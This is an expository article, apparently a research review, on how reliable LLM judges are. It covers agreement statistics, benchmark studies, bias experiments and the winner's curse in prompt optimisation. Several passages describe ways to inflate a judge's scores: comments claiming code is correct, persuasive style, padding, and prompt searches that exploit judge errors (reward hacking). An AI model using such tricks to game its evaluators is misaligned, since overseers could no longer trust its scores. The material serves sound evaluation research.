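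Kappa is hard to interpret when almost all the answers belong in one category. Suppose experts accept 49 of 50 answers and the judge accepts all 50. They agree on 98% of the answers, but the agreement expected by chance is also 98%, so kappa is 0. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses deliberately lopsided validation sets, so it omits kappa and reports two alternatives alongside raw agreement. PABAK assumes that each verdict is equally likely by chance. With two verdicts, it equals twice the agreement minus 1, which is 0.96 in this example. The other alternative, Gwet's AC1, is 0.98.

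Those figures look better, but the judge in the example has never rejected an answer. PABAK reflects how seldom it disagrees with the experts, while kappa reflects that it has shown no ability to tell good answers from bad. The sample contains only one bad answer, so no statistic can estimate the false-positive rate until more are collected.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues measured how much raw agreement overstates the performance of LLM judges in general. In March and April 2026 they tested 21 models from nine providers as judges on three sets of answer pairs with known verdicts. The 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench record which chatbot reply people preferred. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in mathematics, coding, analysis and creative writing, labelled for objective correctness. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

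JudgeBench is the closest of the three to technical question answering, and its results are the easiest to interpret because random guessing would pick the right answer in half the pairs. GPT-4o picked it in 66.7%, only a third of the way from chance to a perfect score, with a kappa of 0.31. Claude Opus 4.6 picked it in 95.6%, with a kappa of 0.88.

On MT-Bench, raw agreement for all 21 judges was between 79% and 85%, but their kappas were between 0.38 and 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap of 34 to 41 percentage points to chance agreement, which can't explain all of it. If the three verdicts (the first answer, the second, or a tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one-third, and a judge with 85% agreement should have a kappa of about 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would correspond to only about 65% agreement.

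Ties probably explain the difference between the raw figures and the kappas. The raw figures exclude every comparison that people called a tie, while the kappas apparently include them. If so, the judges often picked a winner where people saw none. This also matters for optimisation, because a search favours prompts that score higher even when their answers are no better.

The judges' rankings also differed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the twentieth on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had high kappas on all three benchmarks. On MT-Bench the judges' kappas fell within 13.5 points of each other, so small differences decided their rank, whereas on JudgeBench they spread over 60 points. A judge chosen for technical answers because it predicts chat preferences well may often fail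 to recognise the correct answer.

Verdicts were also less stable on the correctness questions. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, the median judge changed its verdict on 17% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 9% of MT-Bench pairs. On MT-Bench, the difference in length between the two answers barely correlated with the verdict (0.01 or less for every judge). This finding covers only one judge prompt and naturally occurring answers, in which length and quality may vary together.

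Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted the models' step-by-step reasoning, mainly to keep the comparison fair. The same models might do better with full reasoning, and newer models have since appeared. But results on JudgeBench vary enough between models to make general statements about "LLM judges" doubtful. A developer who tested only GPT-4o would reach the opposite conclusion about whether the method works from one who tested only Claude Opus 4.6.

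### Programming answers and drug-discovery reports

General benchmarks rarely use the judge prompt, rubric or kind of answer that a developer cares about. Researchers who build a judge for one specialist task can test that exact judge, but usually on far fewer answers.

Van Mullem and colleagues tested their programming-course judge on 100 answers that an expert had also graded from 0 to 5. On average over three runs, the judge's grade matched the expert's on 55% of answers and was within one point on 92%. The rank correlation was 0.80. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.66.

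These are good results for a six-point scale, but the pass mark is 3, so a one-point error between 2 and 3 reverses the decision. In about 8% of cases the judge was off by two points or more. Van Mullem and colleagues also used these 100 answers to revise the judge prompt, adjusting the wording to bring the judge's grades closer to the expert's. The figures therefore measure how well they fitted the judge to these answers, and agreement would probably be lower on new ones.

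Fifty of the answers were long and full of filler, and the other fifty were concise but incomplete. The sample tests for two faults that the researchers had reason to expect. It provides less evidence of whether a judge can detect a wrong diagnosis in a fluent, well-proportioned answer, which is the error a technical judge most needs to catch.

Granqvist and colleagues held back some answers. Five researchers in AI for chemistry graded 30 outputs of the drug-discovery assistant ChatInvent on four dimensions, plus five repeats to check their consistency. Each expert saw the same instructions and background notes as the LLM judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the experts' majority verdict best overall and never differed from it by more than one step.

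However, the judge's errors were consistent within each criterion. On completeness, it was stricter than the experts in all seven disagreements. In four of them, it withheld full marks because a table lacked a column comparing each molecule with the original. In two comments, experts noted the missing column but still called the output complete. The judge applied the note on what the answer should contain literally, while the experts considered whether a chemist could use the result. On structural clarity, the judge was more generous than the experts in all four disagreements. It gave a good clarity mark to an output that was only an error message, because the rubric defined clarity without regard to content.

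The researchers then added graded examples to the judge's prompt to bring its grades closer to the experts'. They drew the examples from 20 of the outputs and tested the new prompt on the other ten. Alignment rose from 0.80 to 0.86 on a measure that gives half credit for grades one step off. The ten outputs had four grades each, so the gain amounts to just five of the 40 grades moving one step closer. The judge was still strict on completeness, but less so.

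### A code-quality judge that rubric edits did not improve

Wahi reports a less successful calibration in the same paper as the production incidents. Wahi had a judge grade directories of code out of 5 and compared the results with experts' reference grades. They disagreed most about code with serious defects, which the judge gave a 4 and the experts gave a 1 or 2. Such errors are much more harmful than disagreements over whether decent code deserves a 3 or a 4, because the judge would let broken code through as good work.

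Wahi edited the rubric four times, but agreement with the expert grades did not improve. A judge can't deduct marks for a defect it doesn't detect, even if the rubric covers it.

When the judge wrote its reasons before scoring the code, exact agreement with the expert grades rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. A language model writes from left to right, so its score can draw on its analysis only if the analysis comes first.

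Those percentages correspond to 23 and 28 matches on the study's 54 directories, a net gain of five. In the most favourable case, the judge went from disagreeing to agreeing on five directories and never the reverse. Even then, five changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in 16. The improvement is plausible because it has a clear mechanism, but the study is too small to establish its size.

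The judge's agreement with expert grades reached 80% on the subset of directories used for tuning, but was only 51.9% on the full set. If both figures come from the same version of the judge, agreement on the directories outside the subset must have been below 51.9%, because the full set includes the subset. Anyone who checked only the tuning subset would have concluded that the judge was nearly ready for use.

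The lower figure, 28 matches in 54 directories, does not by itself show how often the judge agreed with human labels. Only 15 of the directories had them, and the judge could have matched any number of those, from none to all 15. No person had assigned the grades for the other 39. The study is better evidence for two narrower points, that a judge can give high marks to code with serious defects and that agreement can be far higher on the examples used for tuning than on others.

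### Legal exams

Law offers a tougher comparison because exam boards already have experts who grade long answers under official rules. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three models take the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model had to draft a judgment on a case it had not seen. The real examining committee graded the three drafts. GPT-4o also graded them, using criteria taken from the committee's documents and a correct legal analysis of the case.

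| Model that wrote the judgment | Total, committee | Total, judge | Legal provisions (out of 30), committee | Legal provisions, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three drafts against a pass mark of 50 out of 100, while the LLM judge passed them all comfortably. Bielik, a much smaller model trained mainly on Polish text, wrote a draft that resembled an outline and dated the judgment earlier than the appeal it decided. The committee scored it 29 points below the best draft, but the LLM judge scored it only five points below.

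The criterion for legal provisions accounts for much of the difference. The drafts cited articles that didn't exist, misapplied real ones or merely repeated those in the case description. The committee gave no points for any of this, while the judge gave each draft 28 out of 30. One examiner commented that GPT-4.1's draft "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The scores for language and style were closer, with 7, 7 and 3 points from the committee and 8 for each draft from the judge.

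These scores also show how misleading a correlation can be. The Pearson correlation between the committee's totals and the judge's is 0.80, which means the two sets of scores follow a straight line fairly closely, but the mean absolute error is 63 points. Correlation does not reflect that the judge's scores are too high and span too narrow a range, so the correlation alone would make this judge look as good as the programming-course judge.

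Three drafts of one case are too few to estimate how well LLM judges grade legal writing. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was also among the weaker judges on JudgeBench in Norman and colleagues' tests. Still, the Polish result shows that a judge given the official criteria and a correct solution in its prompt may fail to check whether the cited law exists and applies.

*BenGER* had a larger sample and a newer judge, GPT-5.4-mini. Its researchers selected 45 solutions to German law cases: 15 by people working without AI, 15 by people working with it, and 15 by language models alone. Three reviewers graded each solution without knowing where it came from, and the person who wrote the case also graded it, for 180 reviews in total.

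The judge's average score differed from the reviewers' average by only 0.01 points out of 100, but its scores for individual solutions were off by 10.8 points on average. It graded some too high and others too low, and these errors cancelled out in the average. On the 18-point German scale, its typical error was 2.7 points. The correlation with the reviewers' mean was 0.76, and kappa for the pass/fail decision was 0.60. The judge could therefore estimate the average quality of a large batch quite well, but one student's grade would be much less certain.

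On solutions that people wrote, with or without AI, GPT-5.4-mini had a winning rate of 0.60 in the alternative-annotator test, meaning it matched or beat three of the five reviewers. Claude Opus 4.7 also reached 0.60, while four other judges fell short of the 0.5 needed to pass. With only five reviewers, matching or beating one more or one fewer changes the rate by 0.2, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini ran from 0.15 to 0.95. *BenGER* therefore describes the pass as promising but not established.

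The judge did worse on solutions written by language models. Its correlation with the reviewers fell to 0.64. With the case author's grade as the standard, the winning rate fell from 0.60 to zero. Some of the fall may be due to the smaller sample, since there were half as many of these solutions as human ones, but all six judges showed it. Anyone who wants to score a task model needs to know how the judge does on model-written solutions, and a single figure for all 45 solutions would have obscured its weaker results on them.

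### When experts disagree with one another

The three reviewers in *BenGER* often disagreed too, with an average gap of 23.9 points out of 100 between the highest and lowest grades for the same solution. Such disagreement is normal for German law exams. In a 2024 experiment by Hufeld, which *BenGER* cites, 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams, and only 42% of the grades fell within one point of that exam's average grade on the 18-point scale.

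Disagreement between reviewers limits how well even a perfect judge could agree with them. The intraclass correlation for the reviewers' average grade was 0.84. If the reviewers' errors are independent, a judge that measured quality perfectly would have a correlation with that average of about √0.84 = 0.92. The actual judge's correlation of 0.76 should therefore be compared with 0.92 rather than 1. With one reviewer per solution, the same assumptions give a maximum of about 0.80, which would make it hard to tell an excellent judge from a fairly good one. The programming-course study compared its judge with only one expert's grades, so we can't tell how close that judge's 0.80 is to its own maximum.

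Inconsistent expert grades can also make a judge look better than it is. If reviewers' grades differ by 24 points, a judge's score can be far from correct and still fall between them. The alternative-annotator test has the same weakness, because matching an erratic reviewer is easier than matching a careful one. A judge that passes the test could replace such a reviewer, but its individual grades may still be inaccurate.

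Comparisons with a majority vote also need caution. Granqvist and colleagues found that their judge agreed with the majority of experts more than the experts agreed with one another, but warned that the comparison is uneven. Suppose three experts each give the right yes/no verdict 80% of the time, independently. Any two of them agree on 68% of answers, but the majority is right on about 90%, because the other two usually outvote an expert who is wrong. A judge that is also independently right 80% of the time will agree with the majority on about 74% of answers, more than the 68% between experts, even though it is no more accurate than any of them.

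Experts disagree much more on some criteria than on others. In the drug-discovery study, Fleiss's kappa among the experts was 0.63 for completeness and between 0.12 and 0.27 for the other three dimensions. One expert judged that the assistant had done less than its role required in a single output, while another judged this of 13 of the 30, so they had evidently understood the rubric differently. The majority vote contained no bad verdicts for relevancy or clarity. The low kappas on these two dimensions are partly a result of this skew, because kappa can be low when nearly all verdicts are the same, even if raters mostly agree. Agreement on these dimensions, whether among the experts or between them and the judge, is therefore weak evidence that they can recognise an irrelevant or unclear answer.

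Experts can also agree with a judge because they share its mistake. In the programming course, the expert and the judge both marked down the answer that identified a second bug, and their matching grades would have counted as a success for the judge. The risk is greatest when the rubric is incomplete or the error takes a long time to find, as it did for the examiners who at first found the Polish drafts convincing.

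For some technical questions, experts can avoid disagreeing over grades by testing whether the answer works. On the memory question, three engineers might give answer B a 2, a 4 and a 5, depending on how much credit they give for its clear layout. If they are asked only whether the fix will stop the crash, they can find out by trying it.

### Ordinary answers and optimised answers

Each of these studies estimates how often a judge is right about a particular set of answers. Prompt optimisation changes that set because it keeps the prompts whose answers score well, including any whose answers the judge overrates.

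Suppose a judge agrees with experts on 95% of ordinary answers, but on only 10% of answers that are thorough and tidy but wrong. If 2% of the task model's answers are of this second kind, overall agreement is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 10% = 93.3%, which gives a developer good reason to trust the judge. If a search then finds a prompt that raises their share to half, agreement falls to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 10% = 52.5%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

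The original comparison gave little warning because answers like B are rare among ordinary answers. An expert who grades 50 ordinary answers will see one on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none. A sample of 500 would include about ten, enough to suggest a problem if somebody examined them separately. They would barely change the overall figure, though, because a larger sample makes the estimate for ordinary answers more precise but doesn't raise the proportion of bad ones.

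Some searches will not find such a prompt. Agreement with experts may hold up well if the judge's errors are scattered at random, or if no instruction reliably produces the answers it overrates. A study of ordinary answers can't show whether agreement will hold, because that depends on which errors a new prompt could make more common. The Polish drafts and Wahi's defective directories are more useful here than any average, because they identify a kind of error in which the judge does not penalise a serious fault in convincing work.

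*BenGER* shows that a judge's accuracy can fall when the answers come from a different source, even when they were not optimised for the judge's score. A comparison with expert grades made before the prompt search therefore has to be repeated on answers written under the winning prompt. If the judge's scores have risen but the experts' grades have not, the search has found a prompt that raises scores through the judge's errors.

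## Experiments that change an answer's surface or its content

Comparing a judge's scores with expert grades can show that the judge overrates an answer, but not why. If two answers differ in diagnosis, length, layout and tone, any of these could explain the judge's preference. Experimenters separate these effects by changing one property of an answer and scoring it before and after.

### Four versions of one answer

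For the memory question, an experimenter could write two more answers. One keeps B's headings, plan, table and checklist, but names the timestamp as the cause and gives the right fix. The other is as short and plain as A, but blames the garbage collector. Suppose the judge scores all four for correctness:

| | Two sentences | Full page |
|---|---|---|
| **Right cause** | 6 (answer A) | 10 |
| **Wrong cause** | 5 | 9 (answer B) |

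Each row holds the diagnosis fixed. The full page adds four points whether the cause is right or wrong, which is undue sensitivity, because presentation should not affect a score for correctness. Each column holds the presentation fixed. The judge shows insensitivity here, since it deducts only one point for a wrong cause when it should deduct nearly all of them. B scores three points higher than A because it gains four points from its presentation and loses one for being wrong.

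This design works only if each edit changes just what it is meant to change. A language model usually writes the new versions, and it may drop a necessary step or add a useful one. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, had two people check 240 pairs of research ideas that were supposed to differ only in style. The checkers found the substance unchanged in 97.5% of simple paraphrases, but in only 87.5% of versions that combined three kinds of hype. A small difference in scores may therefore come from pairs in which the substance also changed.

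### Twelve biases in one benchmark

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 12 biases with the same method. They started from pairs of answers for which people had recorded a preference. For biases such as length, formatting and confidence, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers so that the worse one gained the feature and the better one lost it. The researchers kept only the rewritten pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the better answer. For other biases, they changed the order of the answers or added a note claiming that most people preferred the worse one. They tested each bias on between 291 and 500 pairs.

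They counted a changed verdict only if the judge had been right before the edit. If a judge was right about 400 original pairs and wrong about 60 of those after the edit, its rate of changed verdicts is 15%. This leaves out pairs the judge got wrong from the start, perhaps because it lacked the knowledge.

| Judge | Length | Attractive formatting | Confident tone | Extra figures and jargon | All biases |
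|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 1.7% | 10.2% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 5.6% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 12.5% | 22.2% |
| Auto-J-13B | 73.8% | 61.9% | 45.5% | 75.1% | 38.5% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 51.2% | 53.2% | 68.4% | 68.6% | 42.4% |

Auto-J and Prometheus are small models trained specifically as judges, but they did much worse than the general-purpose models. Among the stronger judges, citing an authority changed only 3.1% of Claude's verdicts and 5.6% of o4-mini's.

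Claude's 10.2% overstates how strongly these features pulled it towards the wrong answer. The edits turned 384 of its correct verdicts wrong but also turned 291 wrong verdicts correct, so its accuracy fell by only 93 pairs in 4,504, or about two percentage points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the edits turned 1,087 correct verdicts wrong and only 118 wrong verdicts correct, which is a clear pull towards the wrong answer. On the other hand, the filter removed any pair that fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro, and those may be the pairs most likely to fool other strong judges.

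Accuracy on ordinary pairs predicted these results poorly. Two of the *reward models*, which return a score instead of writing a verdict, were right on 83% of the unedited pairs. The edits reversed 11.4% of one model's correct judgements and 23.3% of the other's. The pairs come from general instructions with human preferences, so the rates may differ for technical answers with a known solution.

### The RAND harness and the need for an unchanged copy

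*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free program from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, that generates such tests for any judge and rubric. The program changes an answer's layout, wording or length while keeping its meaning, and separately rewrites the answer so that the correct verdict reverses. It also submits exact copies of an answer to see how much the judge's verdicts vary.

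The researchers tested it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Llama 4 model. FORTRESS and HarmBench test whether models give harmful help, and PERSUADE is a set of school essays graded from 1 to 6. The table gives the average share of answers that received the expected score.

| Change to the answer | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact copies) | 83% | 68% | 38% |
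| Layout (three tests) | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer version | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Rewritten to reverse the verdict | 50% | 63% | not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes did more harm than wording changes. This is doubtful for the essays, because the judges did about as badly on exact copies. On HarmBench, layout changes do seem to have made the scores less accurate. But each test used only about ten original answers, so one answer could move a judge's result by around ten points.

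The last row is more worrying for anyone who relies on a judge to catch errors, because on FORTRESS the judges gave the new correct verdict only half the time. The researchers also edited violations into 16 transcripts of AI agents at work. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, missed five, and the other three judges missed two each. None of the four benchmarks consists of technical questions, so these results are weak evidence of how well the judges would detect a wrong diagnosis.

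### Right and wrong code

Code is a better test of technical judgement because a program's correctness does not depend on anyone's opinion. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect program for each problem. They removed all comments, then made changes that had no effect on what the programs did. In one test they added a comment declaring the code correct. These are the results for Python:

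| Judge | Accepts correct code | Accepts wrong code | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% → 92.2% | 36.9% → 49.0% | 73.9% → 71.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% → 88.1% | 36.5% → 48.2% | 71.6% → 70.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% → 82.8% | 19.3% → 34.7% | 72.5% → 74.1% |

The comment made every judge more lenient. Claude's false-positive rate rose from 19.3% to 34.7%, yet its overall accuracy improved because it had been rejecting a lot of correct code and now accepted more of it. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have thought the comment helped. If a prompt search found the same trick, the trick would raise every program's score, whether or not the program was correct.

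Other changes had less consistent effects. Replacing variable names with random strings of letters raised GPT-4o's acceptance of wrong Python code from 36.9% to 44.6%. Adding an unused function made GPT-4o stricter about Python code but made Gemini more lenient. A comment describing a different task had the largest effect, cutting GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java code from 86.5% to 59.8%. Having the judges write test cases before scoring did not remove these biases.

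The problem has not been confined to these 2024 models. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) kept pairs of code samples unchanged and added cues to the judge prompt, such as a hint that one sample was a refined version. Accuracy rose when the cue favoured the better sample and fell when it favoured the worse one. Distracting material caused the largest change for their GPT-based judge, lowering its accuracy at comparing software tests from 77.46% to 62.51%. A search that rewrites only the task prompt can't edit the judge prompt, but it can produce answers that contain similar cues.

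Judges can also miss naturally occurring errors. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a study from the National University of Singapore, 14 models judged feedback that the same models had written on 366 faulty student programs. They accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but rejected less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. In a sample of mostly correct feedback, such judges would show high overall agreement despite failing to reject most of the incorrect feedback.

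### Research ideas and mathematical proofs

Ji and colleagues measured both faults on the same 600 research ideas, taken from papers at two machine-learning conferences. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the ideas. Some versions changed only the style, for example to sound grander or more confident. Others kept the persuasive style but removed the substance, introduced flaws in the logic or added useful information.

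The four general-purpose judges scored the better version higher in only 50.4% of comparisons that differed in substance. When a sound idea in plain language was compared with a weak one in persuasive language, the sound idea scored higher 55.4% of the time. Ties count as failures, so a rate near 50% is not quite equivalent to guessing. The judges also differed widely. When given no background literature, Qwen3.5-4B scored the better substance higher in 86% of comparisons and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 2%.

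OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, barely changed its scores for different styles when it was given literature from the field, but it also never scored the better substance higher, so stable scores didn't make it a good judge. Style affected scores for clarity most, about twice as much as the average criterion. Some of that effect may be deserved, since style can make an idea clearer. Style also affected scores for feasibility, which is harder to justify.

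Telling the judges to allow for the influence of style made little difference on average. Recognition of better substance rose from 50.4% to 55.1%, while sensitivity to style increased slightly. A separate model, trained to identify the style and warn the judge about it, raised recognition to 75.9% and the win rate of sound, plain ideas to 89.9%. The researchers chose the styles used to train it, so it might do less well with a style that emerged from a prompt search.

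*RealMath-Eval* (2026) tested whether untidy presentation explains why judges misgrade students' mathematics solutions. It took 72 solutions that a judge had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format without changing their logic. The judge was still off by at least that much on 64 of them (88.9%), so most of these errors had to do with the reasoning rather than its presentation.

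The study also gives a reason to distrust tests that use artificial errors. The incorrect steps in real students' solutions were much less predictable to a language model than errors written by language models, even after the change of format. If judges detect predictable errors more easily, a test with artificial errors will overstate how well they detect real ones.

*QEDBench* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, includes a more extreme failure. One algebra problem asked for a proof of a false statement, and some models invented properties to prove it. Human graders gave these proofs 0, but nearly every leading judge gave them 0.9 out of 1. On another problem, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, as judge, also gave 0.9 to a solver that had recognised the error in the question. The judge explained that it had deducted marks because the question probably expected a proof.

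### When the judge does not know the answer

A judge may miss an error because it would have made the same one. *No Free Labels* (2025) found that a judge's agreement with human annotators depended heavily on whether it could answer the question itself. A model that would name the garbage collector as the cause is likely to accept answer B. Its average agreement can still be high if it can answer most of the test questions correctly.

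A reference answer written by a person largely removed this dependence. One written by the judge model itself helped only when that model could already answer correctly. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages and found this leniency.

Even with a reference answer, a judge may rely on what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped in reference answers that contradicted what the judge had learned, and the judge's verdicts became unreliable. This could matter on specialist questions, where the expert's answer may contradict a common misconception that the judge has also learned. References also have gaps, like the colleague's answer that would have failed answer C. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that averaging several judges can't correct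 an error they all make because the reference omits a correct answer.

### When extra length is useful

A longer answer sometimes deserves a higher score. The engineer would benefit if A also explained how to confirm that the dictionary had stopped growing, but not if it repeated the diagnosis three times. A test for length bias has to distinguish useful additions from repetition.

*BabelJudge* (2026) appends repeated sentences, which make an answer longer without adding information. A judge that prefers the padded version is rewarding length. RAND's harness lengthens answers with additional explanation, which some readers might find useful, so a higher score is harder to interpret. Ji and colleagues include a wordier version of each idea and an enriched version with new substance. A good judge should give the wordy version the same score as the plain one, and the enriched version a higher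 score.

No single test of length can suit every judge, because the effect that added detail should have on a score depends on the criterion. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, point out that adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision but raise a score for coverage if the detail was missing.

One proposed remedy is *length-controlled scoring*, which estimates how much of a score is due to length and subtracts it. Suppose a new task prompt raises the average score from 6 to 9 and the average answer length from 100 to 400 words. The developer pads some answers with repetition and finds that every 100 words of padding adds 0.8 points. The 300 extra words then account for 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 points of the 3-point gain, leaving 0.6 points.

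Padding pairs are important to this calculation because longer ordinary answers sometimes score higher for containing necessary steps. A correction estimated from ordinary answers would take away some of that deserved credit. Even a perfect correction removes only the effect of length. The remaining 0.6 points could come from headings or a confident tone, and in the table of four answers the judge still takes off only one point for a wrong cause when both answers are two sentences long. If adding words no longer raised the score, a search might also exploit some other surface feature.

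Zhou and colleagues list length control among existing remedies, but the remedy they tested was retraining the judge on biased examples. None of the experiments described here measured whether length control makes a judge better at choosing correct technical answers.

### A judge's preference for its own answers

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to overrate answers that its own model wrote. It is hard to measure because those answers may be better. If a judge gives its own answers an average score of 8 and another model's answers an average of 6, the gap could be due to bias, quality or both. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores for its own answers with independent verdicts on the same answers. If those verdicts also average 8, the judge's high scores were deserved.

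*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Every model it tested ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges seem to have been responding to something in the text itself. The result doesn't prove that the outside judges were right, since a model could occasionally recognise a merit in its own answer that the others missed.

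A judge that gets a hard question wrong may fail to recognise the error in its own answer. This can also look like self-preference, but the judge might accept the same error from anyone. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controls for this by comparing how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer from a similarly capable model, and counts only the difference as self-preference.

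Models differ in how much they overrate or underrate their own answers. After controlling for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. Claude and GPT judges also tended to favour other models from the same family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of this kind among its judges. Rubrics do not necessarily help. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) both cite work by Pombal and colleagues that found the same preference in rubric-based grading.

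Self-preference matters when a developer compares models. It should matter less when a search compares two prompts for the same task model, because any fixed advantage applies to both. A prompt could still raise the score without improving the answers if it made them read more like the judge's own writing. Since hiding names had so little effect, this could happen even if the task model came from another company.

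### Biases that nobody thought to test

Each of these experiments tests only the changes that somebody chose. RAND's harness has a fixed list, and Ludwick and Hsiao examined how much such a list can miss. They had Claude Opus 5 read each judge's scoring criterion and devise tests to suit it. They ranked 11 judge models by how many of these tests they passed, ranked them again using RAND's tests, and compared both rankings with how well the models detected unfaithful summaries that people had labelled. The rank correlation was 0.85 for the tailored tests but only 0.10 for RAND's, so passing RAND's general tests was almost no guide to how well these judges detected unfaithful summaries. Ludwick and Hsiao designed the tailored method, used RAND's without its optional human review, and compared the rankings for only this one criterion.

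Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, automated the search for new biases, starting from seven known ones. A language model rewrote the worse answer in each pair to add a feature favoured by one of these biases, and the judge explained its wrong verdicts. The language model used the explanations to propose further biases, then tested whether adding each one increased the judge's errors on JudgeBench, the benchmark of objectively correct answers that Norman and colleagues also used. The method kept the biases that increased errors and repeated the process up to four times.

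It reported between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven small judges. These included preferences for unusual information and for the exact wording of a source. On average, the new biases raised error rates by 11.1 percentage points in mathematics and 6.8 in code. The number of biases is probably too high, because the method counted a feature as a bias if it increased errors at all. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had 48, was already wrong on 48.6% of the original pairs, close to guessing. Random changes in its verdicts could have made many harmless features look like biases.

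The researchers also used the method to build a harder version of JudgeBench, then checked the new pairs with strong models and by hand. Four of the five leading models they tested on it did no better than chance. A prompt search also tries changes and keeps those that raise the score, so it could exploit a bias that no experimenter has identified.

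## What theory predicts when an imperfect score is maximised

How much harm a prompt search does by exploiting a judge's errors depends on the type of error. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

judge score = answer quality + bias + noise

*Noise* and *bias* are the random and systematic errors of measurement theory. In a prompt's average score, noise comes from chance variation in which questions are in the set, which answers the task model writes and which grades the judge gives. Bias recurs whenever the judge scores the same kind of answer. Any score fits the equation, so it gives no predictions until we consider what happens to each error when a search selects for a high total. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as growth in the bias while quality stays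 flat or falls, and planted known biases in a judge to produce it.

### The luckiest of twenty prompts

Suppose a search uses an unbiased judge to compare 20 equally good prompts. It scores each prompt on 50 answers, and the noise in each answer's score is independent, with a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging 50 answers reduces the standard deviation to 0.25 ÷ √50 = 0.0354. Any one prompt's average is as likely to be too low as too high, but the search keeps the highest of the 20. If the noise is roughly normal, the highest average is about 1.87 standard deviations above the true value, on average. The winning score is therefore about 1.87 × 0.0354 = 0.066 too high.

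If every prompt deserves 0.600, the developer will typically see a best score of about 0.666 and may report a gain that doesn't exist. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, because the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who overestimated the item most. Arbuzov (2026) points out in *Decision System Engineering* that when the candidates are equally good, the winner is the one with the largest error.

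Scoring the winning prompt on a fresh set of questions removes the excess, because its luck on the first set doesn't carry over. Its new average is as likely to be too low as too high. Running the judge again on the same 50 answers would not be enough, because the luck in the questions and answers would remain. The excess grows slowly with the number of prompts and shrinks with the number of answers. It is 0.089 with 100 prompts and 50 answers each, and 0.033 with 20 prompts and 200 answers each.

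Real prompts differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for how much. If the 20 prompts' true qualities have the same standard deviation as the noise, 0.0354, the winner scores about 0.093 above the average prompt, and half of that lead is genuine. Choosing the highest-scoring prompt is still better than choosing at random, even though its score overstates the gain.

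However, it may not beat keeping the old prompt. After the first rewrite of a simple instruction, Hu and Tang found that only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace. If a rewrite is truly worse by one standard error of the comparison, it will still look better by chance about 16% of the time, with an average measured gain of half a standard error. In theory, a loop that accepts such rewrites can make the prompt steadily worse while logging only gains.

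Their experiments show how large the winner's curse can be. Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting banking queries and solving school mathematics problems. A program marked each answer right or wrong, so there was no judge whose biases the search could exploit. With 16 questions in the selection set, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

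The same thing happened with GEPA, an established prompt optimiser. On the banking queries, its score on 16 validation questions rose by 18.8 points, but accuracy on separate questions rose by only 1.2. On question classification, the reported gain was 38.8 points and the real one was 19.2, so a search can produce a substantial improvement even when the reported gain is too high.

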